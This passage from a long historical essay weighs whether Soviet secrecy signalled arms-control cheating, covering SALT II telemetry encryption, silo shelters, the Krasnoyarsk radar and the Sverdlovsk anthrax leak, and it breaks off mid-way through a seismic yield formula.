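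The American findings are not easy to reconcile with each other either. A secret American report from 1984, which a newspaper obtained, stated that encryption had kept the United States from identifying the characteristics of new Soviet missiles. According to *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts* (Gertz, 1985), the report found no "alternative, normally available sources of data" for the SS-24, the SS-25 and the submarine-launched SS-N-20. Yet in February 1985 the White House cited "convincing evidence" from two years of testing that the SS-25 was a second new type.

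Both statements could be true if most of the evidence came from radar and from the one test for which officials had data on the warhead's share of the throw-weight. In that case, encryption made verification harder but not impossible. It still broke the clause, which forbade impeding verification as well as preventing it. But if the Soviets were trying to hide an illegal missile, encryption had not worked very well.

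### Deadlock in the SCC

American diplomats complained at the SCC that encryption was a "serious obstacle" to any new agreement. According to *Technology and politics*, the Soviets replied by asking for a detailed description of the data the United States needed, and which of those data it believed they were encrypting. In the secret report that Gertz saw, the reply came from a Soviet official who asked what information the Americans could not pick up.

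These requests differ. A government that has promised not to withhold essential data can fairly ask which data are essential, but it has no comparable reason to ask where the other side's equipment falls short. The Soviets may have asked both questions, or the two accounts may describe the same request, which American officials put in the worst light in their secret report.

American officials refused to say which telemetry channels they needed. A list would have revealed which channels they could interpret and how much they depended on telemetry. It would also have shown the Soviets what to falsify if they meant to cheat. So the Soviets could truthfully say that nobody had told them what they were doing wrong, and the Americans that the Soviets were using a complaint to gather intelligence.

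In 1979, Graybeal told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that discussions of telemetry would be among the most sensitive and dangerous that SALT II would require. He warned of a "slippery slope" on which American officials would reveal what they knew and which channels they needed. He said the United States must not let the Soviets use the SCC to collect intelligence, because their uncertainty about American monitoring was one of the best deterrents to cheating.

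Yet in the same testimony he defended the vague wording that would make those discussions necessary. He also knew of no case in which the need to protect sources had stopped the United States from raising a complaint and explaining it. American representatives had done so over the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence missile. If national security was at stake, he said, the government could always "lay the pictures on the table," as it had in the Cuban missile crisis.

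Telemetry was harder to disclose than photographs. If the United States showed the Soviets a satellite picture of a missile silo, it revealed that it had good cameras in orbit, which they already knew, and they could not easily move the silo. If it showed them a reading from a particular channel, Soviet engineers could scramble or move that channel before the next flight. Graybeal was right that vague wording made it easier to accuse the Soviets, but it also made the accusation nearly impossible to settle, and he did not explain how the two sides would resolve that problem.

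The Americans could have demanded a total ban on encryption by both sides without revealing which channels they wanted. The United States had passed over such a ban in 1978, so it bears part of the blame for the deadlock. A narrower solution may also have been possible. Because the treaty openly limited throw-weight, the Americans could have asked the Soviets to demonstrate the SS-25's throw-weight by any method they liked. Neither Krass nor Gertz mentions such an offer from either side.

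When the Americans asked why data from an SS-25 test had been concealed, the Soviet commissioner denied concealing it, then added that neither side had "strict obligations" under an unratified treaty. Lawyers often argue this way, so the second answer isn't an admission, but it fell far short of what Ustinov had promised.

Krass thought that the Reagan administration had not tried very hard in the SCC because it was reluctant to recognise the legitimacy of a body that was part of the SALT process. If so, the Soviets had less reason to offer anything there. Meanwhile, the administration was telling Congress that its requests for corrective action had been ignored.

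### What each reading explains badly

Of the four tests for concealment, timing gives the least clear result. The Soviets were encrypting before SALT II existed, so the treaty didn't prompt them to start. Robinson reported that they stopped after an American complaint in the SCC and then started again, while Krass described a fairly steady rise from 1977. If Robinson was right, Moscow could stop the encryption when it chose to, which makes it look less like habit. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence similarly found that Soviet concealment in general had been expanding until the United States pressed the issue in the SCC, and then stopped expanding.

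The choice of which missile tests to encrypt suggests military habit rather than intent to cheat. The Soviets encrypted tests of the SS-24 as well as the SS-25, although the SS-24 was the new type that the treaty allowed them. They might have done this as cover for cheating, but a military that only wanted to protect its latest weapons would also have encrypted both.

The Soviets' response to complaints counts against them more heavily. They had years to release a few channels or suggest another way of checking throw-weight, and there is no sign that they did either. Their question about which data Washington needed was reasonable the first time. After that, a government that wanted to settle the matter could have made its own offer, since its engineers knew which readings went into a throw-weight calculation.

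The Soviets had a plausible innocent reason to encrypt the data, which was to hide how accurate their missiles were. An American official told Robinson that this would not have worked because the United States had a secret way of measuring accuracy without telemetry, but the Soviets may not have known that. Hiding accuracy is a good reason to encrypt data from the guidance system and the release of the warhead, but a weaker reason to encrypt launch-weight data from the first minutes of flight.

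Ustinov's public statements are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the view that the Soviets encrypted test data out of habit. Ustinov, who was in charge of the Soviet armed forces, had said that some test data were essential to verification and that his side would leave them unencrypted. An officer who had never heard of SALT might encrypt everything without thinking, but the ministry had been told what the limits were. It seems likely that the Soviets violated the clause and that senior officials knew it.

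The SS-24 and the test that the Americans could read are both evidence against the stronger bad-faith reading, that the Soviets were hiding an illegal missile. If the Soviets encrypted the data to hide the SS-25's weight, sending even one flight's data in a form that revealed the warhead's share of that weight was a serious blunder. Such a blunder is possible, but a wish to keep new missiles secret explains nearly all of the encryption, even if no missile was illegal. The encryption therefore adds little to the case that the SS-25 was illegal, which has to rest on what the missile weighed.

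### Open telemetry under START

In 1985 Krass saw three ways to resolve the dispute. The two sides could ban encryption, they could give up limits that needed telemetry to check, or the United States could ratify SALT II and work out in the SCC exactly what "impede" meant. He thought the third would lead to endless argument. For example, one side might drop a telemetry channel because its engineers no longer needed it, and the other might protest that the channel was vital. He preferred the ban, though he expected the Soviets to want a large concession in return.

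The two governments chose the ban when they signed START in July 1991. Article X required each side to broadcast all the telemetry from its missile tests. With limited exceptions, it also forbade either side to encrypt or jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam or store it in a capsule for recovery. After each flight, the testing side had to hand over tapes of the broadcast and the information needed to interpret them, so the other side no longer had to work out from dozens of flights that, for example, a reading of 50 meant 51.95 degrees. Because the rule covered all telemetry, neither side had to tell the other which channels it cared about.

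START also required the Soviets to declare each missile's throw-weight, and they gave 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25. SALT II's 5 percent rule would have limited an update of a 600-kilogram missile to 630 kilograms. START had its own rules for measuring throw-weight, so the figures may not exactly match SALT II's, but small differences in method can't explain a gap of two-thirds. The Reagan administration was very probably right that the SS-25 was a second new type. The warhead rule is harder to judge because it also depends on the warhead's weight, which had to be at least 500 kilograms for a missile with a throw-weight of 1,000.

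The declared figures are much better evidence of a violation than the encryption was. They also make the encryption look more suspicious in hindsight, because the data the Soviets withheld on the SS-25 included a number that would have embarrassed them. But they withheld the same kind of data on the SS-24, where they had no such number to hide.

START expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, did not limit throw-weight, so verifying it depended much less on telemetry. It dropped the general ban on encryption and required each side to share data on up to five test flights a year, mainly as a gesture of openness. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and that June the United States stopped sending telemetry in response. New START and its duty to exchange test data ended on 5 February 2026.

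## Covered silos and other physical concealment, on both sides

Officials could complain about covers over silos and vehicles more safely than about telemetry, because objecting to a net revealed little about their own side's monitoring. Later photographs would also show whether the net was still there. The State Department described several such complaints in the July 1979 compliance report that the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations printed with its hearing. Some were Soviet complaints about covers over American silos.

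### The increase in 1974

American analysts had followed Soviet concealment since before the 1972 agreements, and during 1974 they saw it increase substantially around strategic weapons programmes. The State Department judged that the concealment had not prevented the United States from verifying the agreements, but could do so if it kept expanding. American representatives raised this with the Soviets, and in early 1975 analysts concluded that the concealment no longer appeared to be expanding. This was a modest success, since the Soviets had not necessarily reversed the 1974 increase.

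It is also not certain that the complaint caused the change. Graybeal told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the United States first raised compliance questions in the SCC at a special session in early 1975, so the expansion ended at about the same time as the formal complaint, or before it. Moscow may have had earlier warning, because several American publications had printed articles about alleged Soviet violations before the session.

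The Soviets may also have finished testing something they wanted to hide. In a report from the CIA's archive, photo interpreters described "unprecedented concealment efforts" at Plesetsk, a test range in northern Russia, during development of the SS-16. Crews used canvas and netting to hide equipment and activity before and during the flight tests, which took place in the first half of the 1970s. If those tests accounted for much of the increase in 1974, the concealment might have levelled off even if no one had complained.

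The Soviets went to unusual lengths at Plesetsk to hide tests of the SS-16, a mobile missile. The tests were legal at the time, because the Interim Agreement did not prohibit developing or testing mobile missiles. This supports the view that Soviet secrecy was military habit, since a new weapon gives a secretive army more to hide.

### A net over a test silo

In early 1977 the Americans saw a large net over a launcher that Soviet crews were converting at a test range. The net could hide work to widen the silo. An agreed statement attached to the Interim Agreement barred both sides from significantly enlarging their silos while modernising them. The Americans had wanted this rule because a narrow silo would not hold the largest Soviet missile, the SS-9.

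American negotiators first raised the net in the SALT II talks, where the two sides were already discussing concealment. They also argued that it could make the limit on silo size harder to verify. The Soviets replied that the Interim Agreement did not apply to what they were doing. They may have been relying on a separate agreed statement that restricted the number and purpose of test launchers but not their size. The Americans could answer that the limit on size covered land-based silos and did not exempt those at test ranges.

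The Soviets later removed the net without conceding the legal point. This was an easy way to end the argument, especially if the crews had finished their work by then. The State Department did not report finding an enlarged silo underneath. The removal is therefore weak evidence against cheating, but it suggests that the Soviets were willing to relax their secrecy when a complaint was specific and they had little to lose.

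### American shelters over Minuteman silos

Between 1962 and 1972, American crews building or modernising silos for the Minuteman missile worked under shelters of 300 or 700 square feet. In 1973, the year after the Interim Agreement took effect, they began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, roughly the area of a tennis court, while they modernised and strengthened the silos. Between four and twelve of these shelters were up at any time, and each stayed in place for ten days to four weeks, depending on the weather.

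Washington said the shelters protected the work from the weather, but Moscow said they could be deliberate concealment and that the Americans should stop using them. The Soviets had a good argument, because although the exemption for current practices probably protected the small shelters, which predated the agreement, it is hard to see how it protected new ones almost four times as large as the biggest of the old.

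The Soviet complaint was more serious than it looks from the small number of shelters in use at once. If the crews had moved the shelters straight from one silo to the next all year, they could have covered between 50 and 440 of the roughly 1,000 Minuteman silos annually.

In early 1977 the two governments confirmed that neither should use shelters that impeded verification, and the United States cut the size of its shelters by almost half, which still left them about twice as large as any from before 1973. The Soviets said the smaller shelters still hindered their monitoring. American officials answered that they had always complied with the agreement and did not need to do more.

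The Soviets returned to the subject in November 1978, during the SALT II talks. The treaty would limit launchers for missiles with multiple warheads, and they said they had trouble telling the silos of the single-warhead Minuteman II from those of the multiple-warhead Minuteman III. The shelters made this harder, because crews could in principle have swapped one missile for the other out of sight. The Americans offered to give up the shelters and stopped using them in May 1979. The two sides then recorded in SALT II that neither would cover silos with shelters that impeded verification.

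A Soviet analyst who applied the four tests for concealment to these shelters would have had reason to worry. The Americans had enlarged them soon after signing an agreement, and the shelters covered the objects that the agreement limited. When the Soviets complained, the Americans gave them half of what they wanted and insisted that the United States was complying. Only the test of an innocent explanation clearly favoured the United States, because bad weather accounted for how long each shelter stayed up.

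There is no sign that the Americans were hiding a violation, so the case shows that a complying government can fail several of these tests at once, and that concealment which grows after a treaty is weaker evidence of cheating than it first appears. This is only one case, from a more open society than the Soviet Union. But Graybeal, who had received the Soviet complaints as the American commissioner, called the shelters the only "real and legitimate" concern Moscow had raised.

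American officials found it hard to see their own conduct as suspicious. The United States had retired 177 old missile launchers, some of which were still largely intact. Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, "We find absolutely nothing wrong with that because we are the good guys."

### Silos that were not for missiles

In 1973 American analysts discovered that the Soviets were building extra silos of a different design at some launch sites. If these were for missiles, the Soviets were breaking the Interim Agreement's ban on new fixed launchers. Graybeal ranked this second in importance among the eight compliance questions the United States raised under SALT I.

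The Soviets said the silos were hardened launch-control centres, protected posts from which crews would control the missiles. The Americans discussed the silos with them during 1975 and 1976 and gathered more intelligence. They closed the matter in early 1977 because the silos were serving as control centres, but kept watching in case that changed.

The Soviet explanation helped because it was specific enough to check. Unlike a general assurance of compliance, the claim that a silo housed launch controls told analysts what to look for. Even so, about four years passed between the first suspicion and the end of the discussion, and a verdict published in 1973 would probably have been wrong.

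American officials dispelled another suspicion without help from Moscow. In 1975 they investigated incidents in which the Soviets might have used something like a laser to blind American satellites, which would have been a serious breach. They found that the satellites had detected large fires along broken gas pipelines.

### The 41 late launchers

The Soviets also broke a rule without hiding it. The Interim Agreement allowed them up to 950 missile launchers on submarines, but each one above 740 had to replace an older launcher. Procedures from July 1974 required them to start dismantling the old launcher when the new submarine left port for sea trials, and to finish within four months. The dismantling was meant to make restoring an old silo take longer than building a new one.

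By early 1976 the Soviets had 51 launchers to dismantle, and they had not finished 41 of them on time. American officials were preparing to complain when the Soviets admitted the delay. The Soviets promised to catch up by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials before then. The State Department reported that they met both conditions.

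The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson gave a different account in September 1979, writing that the Soviets had falsely claimed to be finished in June and that American intelligence had found the work incomplete until October. Officials deleted parts of their reply before publishing the hearing, so the published reply does not settle the matter. Both accounts could be right if the Soviets had disabled the launchers by June but had not completed every step in the procedures. Raymond McCrory of the CIA testified that there was no evidence the Soviets had ever had more working launchers than the agreement allowed. Graybeal nonetheless called the delay a clear violation of the procedures, and the only violation he knew of.

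The Soviets had also been candid about an earlier count. In 1975 American intelligence expected them to report having put six submarine launchers above the 740 mark into service. They reported 23, which the Americans then confirmed. The Soviets could not have known how many launchers the Americans had counted, so fear of discovery may explain some of this honesty. But a government that lied whenever it could would probably have reported a lower number first.

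Howard Stoertz, the intelligence officer responsible for strategic affairs, thought the admission about the late launchers had been difficult for Moscow and must have needed approval from the top. The political leaders could therefore overrule any instinct for secrecy among their officers. They did so over old silos, which satellites could photograph whether or not the Soviets admitted anything. The Americans sometimes went further and made dismantling easy to photograph. According to Time, the US Navy laid pieces of its dismantled submarines on docks for Soviet satellites to see.

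### Camouflage at Plesetsk

In December 1985 the Reagan administration charged that the Soviets were concealing the link between the SS-25 and its launcher at Plesetsk. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Soviet noncompliance* lists this as a separate issue from encryption. SALT II limited launchers, and a mobile missile's launcher is a vehicle. To count these vehicles, the Americans had to know what one looked like carrying its missile.

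Gertz obtained details from the secret version of the administration's report. Officials wrote that they had routinely seen what appeared to be the SS-25 launcher under camouflage near its garage, but had never seen the launcher and its missile canister uncovered at the test site. They also accused the Soviets of concealing two test silos there.

The camouflage hid a launcher's appearance better than its presence. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Probable SS-X-25 Mobile ICBM Signature* explains how analysts probably identified a large canvas-covered object at Plesetsk in 1984. Cleared patches and marks in the snow suggested that a launcher had stood there on levelling jacks. Another note in the CIA's archive mentions camouflaged equipment in the same area about five hours before an SS-25 test launch.

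In 1984 Soviet officials assured the Americans that their troops had strict orders against hiding missiles or launchers, including with camouflage. They denied the concealment again in spring 1985. The Americans replied that they had seen "numerous instances" of it and that it appeared to be "standard practice in that test program".

These denials are stronger evidence against Moscow than the canvas is. The United States had acknowledged its Minuteman shelters and explained their purpose, while the Soviets denied something the Americans had repeatedly photographed. The Soviet diplomats may not have known what was happening at the range, just as some Soviet diplomats in the early SALT talks had not known about their own side's military activities. That would excuse the first denial more easily than the second, because they had time to ask before making the second.

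The concealment at Plesetsk probably broke SALT II, but it is weaker evidence that the SS-25 itself was illegal. The Soviets had used canvas and netting at the same range to hide the SS-16 a decade earlier. They also had a strong military reason to hide the new launcher's appearance. When Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, announced in October 1985 that the Soviets were deploying the SS-25, he said it could travel by road and operate from garages with sliding roofs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*. A missile like this is safer in a war if the enemy can't recognise its launcher. Hiding the launcher would also make a limit on launchers harder to verify, so the Soviets could have broken the concealment rule while protecting a legitimate military secret.

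### Why complaints stopped working

In 1979 Buchheim gave the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations a written summary of the previous four years. He wrote that in every case the United States had raised, either the Soviets had stopped the questionable practice or later information had removed the concern. For example, shortly after the Americans complained, the Soviets had stopped a suspicious use of an air-defence radar during missile tests. But in a February 1987 directive, reproduced by the Office of the Historian, Reagan wrote that the Soviets had failed to correct their violations or explain them adequately.

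The contrast is real, but the two administrations had different standards. In 1975 American officials were satisfied when Soviet concealment stopped expanding. Reagan's officials wanted the Soviets to end each violation, so concealment that had levelled off would still have counted as a breach. Carter's officials were also trying to persuade the Senate to approve SALT II, which gave them a reason to present past complaints as successes. Complaints did not fail completely in the 1980s. In a 1986 directive, the White House conceded "modest indications of improvement" in one or two areas, though it saw no real progress overall.

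Those who suspected bad faith could explain the change by what was at stake. A Heritage Foundation paper on SALT I argued that the Soviets had embraced the spirit of arms agreements only when it served their interests. On this view, Moscow made concessions in the 1970s because it wanted SALT II and lost almost nothing by removing a net. By 1985 the Soviets were deploying the SS-25, and satisfying Washington would have meant giving up a valuable new missile.

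The other explanation puts more of the blame on Washington. In 1979 Buchheim had warned senators that the Soviets would tolerate blunt accusations in private, even of cheating, but reacted badly to them in public. He expected "pretty good behavior" from them if Americans moderated their public language. The Reagan administration published its charges, and Jerry Everard argues in his thesis, *Arms Control Discourse*, that it also played down the SCC between 1981 and 1985 and that public allegations of cheating made useful discussion there harder. In June 1985 the Soviet news agency Tass dismissed the charges as mythical and imaginary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

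The administration's own planning offers some support for this. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document*, a paper for the session that began on 9 October 1985, lists the SS-16 and the verification of mobile missiles among the issues that officials had not yet decided whether to pursue. Less than three months later, the administration told Congress that concealment of the SS-25's launcher was a violation.

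But publicity doesn't explain the Soviet response at Plesetsk well. Moscow gave its assurance about strict orders in a diplomatic exchange in 1984, more than a year before Washington publicly made this particular charge. If the Soviets needed privacy to change course, they had it on this issue and did not use it. Their general resentment of the first noncompliance report may have made them less cooperative, but it did not oblige them to make a false statement.

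A better explanation is that SALT had become less valuable to both governments. Graybeal predicted in 1979 that the Soviets would work hard to keep compliance disputes from undermining the agreements as long as they thought SALT served their interests. When they objected to the Minuteman shelters, the two sides were negotiating a new treaty and each was asking the other to uncover silos. Both eventually accepted the same rule. By 1985 the United States was demanding that the Soviets obey a treaty it had declined to ratify. The Soviets therefore had less to gain by giving way, whether they were cheating or only being secretive, so their refusal in the 1980s is weaker evidence of bad faith than a refusal in 1977 would have been.

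All these comparisons also leave out anything the Americans failed to notice. Everard illustrates this familiar sceptics' point with a quote from Amrom Katz, a reconnaissance specialist who had worked on verification at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". The record can therefore show how the Soviets responded when the Americans noticed something, but not how often they cheated. At Plesetsk the interpreters recognised a covered launcher by marks in the snow, a clue they might not have had in summer.

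## What later disclosures showed about secrecy and violation

Until 1986 Americans judged Soviet compliance almost entirely from outside. Over the next decade, Soviet leaders let foreigners into secret sites and admitted one violation, Boris Yeltsin admitted another after the Soviet Union collapsed, and a Soviet official's papers reached an archive in California. The new evidence confirmed some of the Reagan administration's charges and refuted others, and it showed that secrecy was a poor guide to which were true. The Soviets built an illegal radar in plain view, kept foreigners out of a nuclear test site where they were obeying the rules, and hid a large biological weapons programme even from many of their own officials.

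### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A large radar deep inland might guide interceptor missiles as part of a forbidden national defence. Such radars take years to build, so finding one could be the first sign that a country was preparing to break out of the treaty. The treaty did allow large inland radars for tracking objects in space.

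In July 1983 an American satellite detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The Soviets had been building it for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, but cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed its discovery. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a 1985 press article in the CIA's archive, reported that the radar was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking satellites.

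Few American experts believed the Soviets, and the doubters included supporters of arms control such as Paul Warnke, who had led the SALT II talks under Carter. But the experts disagreed about what the radar was for. Some officials thought it would direct a missile defence, because it stood near important missile bases. Twenty senators made this argument in a 1988 letter attached to *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, a memorandum by the national security adviser, Powell. They calculated that the inland site gave the Soviets at least six minutes less warning, which would be odd for an early-warning radar.

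*The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a simpler explanation from the CIA's analysts. In an internal report of June 1986, they concluded that the radar would close a gap in Soviet early warning, and that the Soviets had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. The agency did not declassify the report until 2000. Reagan's directive of February 1987, published by the Office of the Historian, still listed the radar among signs that Moscow might be preparing a national missile defence.

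### Why the Soviets chose the site

Later Russian accounts support the CIA's explanation. Podvig (2002) reports in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the Soviet government ordered two radars of a new type in 1975, at Pechora in the north and Gabala in Azerbaijan. An initial plan for expanding the network, from 1976 and 1977, named four other places but not Krasnoyarsk. The government approved the Krasnoyarsk radar in September 1979 to cover the northeast.

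Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) discusses a 1995 book in which two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolai Detinov, described the choice of site. A legal site such as Norilsk, in the Arctic, had harsh weather and nothing in place to support construction. The inland site at Krasnoyarsk was much cheaper. After a long internal debate, Ustinov and the General Staff tipped the decision towards it. Savel'yev and Detinov wrote that nobody imagined how much political trouble would follow.

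Podvig writes that the Soviets hoped to avoid a conflict with the treaty by classifying the radar as a space-tracking station. It would have tracked satellites, but it was of the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala.

Savel'yev and Detinov had worked within the Soviet system, and an explanation based on construction costs reflects better on that system than a plan for nuclear war would. But their account agrees with the CIA's, which American analysts reached independently. Even by this account, Soviet leaders chose to break a treaty to save money, and they gained little. Podvig judged that the gap in the northeast was not a serious problem, because the only American missiles that could exploit it were submarine missiles unsuited to a disarming first strike.

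### The visit and the admission

In September 1987 Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist close to Mikhail Gorbachev, got permission to show the radar to Americans. Three Democratic congressmen, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, spent four hours there with four congressional aides and two scientists. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), they took about 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete. The building was shoddy and at least two years from completion, and it had no protection against a nuclear blast. The visitors concluded that it would probably never serve a missile defence and did not yet violate the treaty.

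The congressmen were probably right about the missile defence, but the quality of the concrete had little to do with whether the radar was legal. That depended mainly on the radar's type, location and direction, and satellites had already shown the last two. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that *Jane's Defence Weekly* had published a commercial satellite photograph in April 1987 that appeared to confirm the American charge. The congressmen may have meant that an unfinished radar could not count as a deployed one.

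Anthony Battista, an electronics expert on the trip, was more careful and thought the radar was most likely for early warning, though not very good at it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Radar enigma* also questioned his companions' reasoning. Some had stressed that the radar was above ground, but radars do not work well underground because the signals would bounce off the bunker walls.

Soviet officials already knew that the radar was illegal. On 24 December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, had reviewed a speech by Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director. In a note for his superiors, Katayev (1986) wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inward. He added that Soviet officials had given the Americans many explanations based on space tracking, but the Americans disputed them.

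In October 1987 Gorbachev told the American secretary of state, George Shultz, that work on the Krasnoyarsk radar would stop for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept only its dismantling. A month later six senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, signed a paper on how to respond. *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive) contains no argument that the radar was legal. The officials proposed a longer pause in exchange for a halt to American work on a radar in Britain. As a last resort, they would dismantle the Krasnoyarsk equipment if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years.

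The same officials wrote that all the other American accusations about the ABM Treaty were biased and untrue, including the charge that Moscow was laying the foundation for a national missile defence. This is not conclusive, because officials can repeat public positions in private. But these officials were advising their own leadership on what to concede, and they treated Krasnoyarsk differently from the other accusations.

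In July 1988 a Soviet negotiator, Viktor Karpov, offered to dismantle the radar but still insisted that it was for tracking "space objects", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Reagan's advisers were then divided over whether to declare a "material breach", which would have legally entitled the United States to suspend the treaty. Opponents argued that the declaration would look weak because no agency wanted a suspension.

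In September 1989, Shevardnadze stopped claiming that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space. He told Shultz's successor, James Baker, that the Soviets had built an early-warning radar there because it was convenient and cheap, and that they would take it down. In October he told the Soviet parliament that the station was an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. Hoffman finds this dubious, since Shevardnadze had signed the bargaining paper almost two years earlier. The officials who approved the site in 1979 presumably knew from the start that it was a violation.

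### A violation in plain view

The radar counts against reading Soviet concealment as a sign of cheating. It stood uncovered, so an analyst who looked for violations only where the Soviets were hiding equipment would have missed it. The surviving evidence also suggests that the suspected motive was wrong. The Soviets had already scaled back their plans for the missile defence around Moscow by 1972, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002).

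The radar is no easier to explain for those who attributed Soviet secrecy to habit. Many of them had expected Moscow to avoid a blatant breach, but Ustinov and the General Staff misjudged the political damage or did not much care about it. Habit might lead an officer to refuse to discuss a radar, but it does not explain why officials invented a lawful purpose for this one, which was an attempt to get around a rule.

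The Soviets concealed the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar. Although this concerns only one decision, it is better evidence of bad faith than canvas over a missile launcher, because a complying state has very little reason to prepare a false legal defence.

The need for early warning was real. The United States removed the legal obstacle when it left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Russia now operates an early-warning radar in the same area, at Yeniseysk, according to *Early warning*, a survey of the Russian system in 2026.

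### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, died of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected that a military laboratory in the city had accidentally released spores into the air. If so, the Soviets might have been violating the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making and stockpiling germ weapons but allows defensive research.

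The official denials could not settle the matter, because the Soviet government also hid accidents that had nothing to do with treaties. Tsypkin recounts that when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, the government's first reaction was again to hide the disaster. It might therefore have lied even about a leak from a lawful laboratory.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been asking Soviet officials since 1983 for permission to investigate the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson 1986) records his trip to Moscow in 1986 to discuss it. For some years he found the explanation that contaminated meat was the cause plausible. In 1992 the Russian government finally let him take a team to the city. Days before he left, Yeltsin, who had run the Communist Party in Sverdlovsk in 1979, said that military work had caused the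 outbreak.

Autopsy evidence supported his account. Soviet pathologists had kept tissue from the victims even though the KGB had confiscated hospital records. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* describes 42 autopsies in which they found bleeding and dead tissue in the lymph nodes that drain the lungs. This showed that the victims had breathed in the spores, because people who get anthrax from eating infected meat usually have damage in the intestines instead.

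*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) provided the other evidence by mapping where the victims had been before they fell ill. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the northerly wind that had blown shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that contaminated meat could hardly have produced.

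The investigation proved that there had been a leak and that the Soviet government had lied about it, but it did not by itself prove a treaty violation. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the laboratory had released between a few milligrams and just under a gram of spores. A large research experiment might have released that much. To show that the Soviets were making weapons, investigators needed to know what the laboratory and others like it were doing.

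### A programme hidden inside the state

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a long history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas based on interviews, memoirs and documents, shows that the Soviet Union expanded its work on germ weapons after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. Medical Xpress' *Study generates Soviet anthrax pathogen genome from autopsy specimens* (2016) describes Soviet production of anthrax spores as industrial in scale.

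The programme's managers used layers of cover stories. They told outsiders that an institute did civilian research, and told some employees that they were working on defence against foreign germ weapons. Few political leaders knew about the whole programme, nor did most of the Soviet diplomats who spoke in support of the convention. Soviets did not always know where their own research facilities were, a problem Meselson discussed in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*.

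Insiders did more than any satellite to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. The British and American governments protested privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited several Biopreparat sites, where their hosts still denied making weapons. Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. Russian officials later retreated from his admission, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

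The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest case for the bad-faith reading. The Biological Weapons Convention clearly banned such work, the programme was large, and its managers designed the secrecy to hide a violation. Some Soviet participants said they had assumed the Americans were secretly doing the same, which may explain why they joined in but does not make the programme lawful.

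Harold Brown's "double bind" did not apply here, because a weapons plant looks much like a vaccine plant from above. Routine secrecy also helped hide the work, since people were already used to not asking about neighbouring laboratories.

It is harder to say what the programme implies about covered missiles and encrypted tests. The convention had no inspections and, unlike the SALT agreements, did not depend on satellites for enforcement. Soviet leaders could therefore have reasonably judged that they were unlikely to get caught breaking it but likely to get caught building extra missile silos. The germ weapons prove that the leaders were willing to cheat on an important treaty, but not that they cheated wherever they kept secrets.

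### How the other charges fared

The Reagan administration was right about the biological programme, but it had linked that charge to a much weaker one, that the Soviets had supplied fungal toxins for attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Refugees from Laos had described a "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists found pollen in samples of the yellow material and argued that it was the droppings of wild bees.

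By February 1987 Reagan was reporting no confirmed toxin attacks in 1986, and new studies of continuing reports had found nothing. He kept the finding about earlier years, according to the directive published by the Office of the Historian. The United States never formally withdrew that finding. The yellow rain charge now looks unlikely, though nobody can rule out that someone used a toxin in a remote area more than forty years ago.

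The charge about nuclear tests was wrong, mostly because of an error in geology. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, and the Americans estimated Soviet explosions from the seismic waves they produced. A simplified version of the calculation is

m = a + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

- m is the magnitude of the seismic waves.
- Y is the explosive yield in kilotons.
- a is a number that depends on the rock at the test site.

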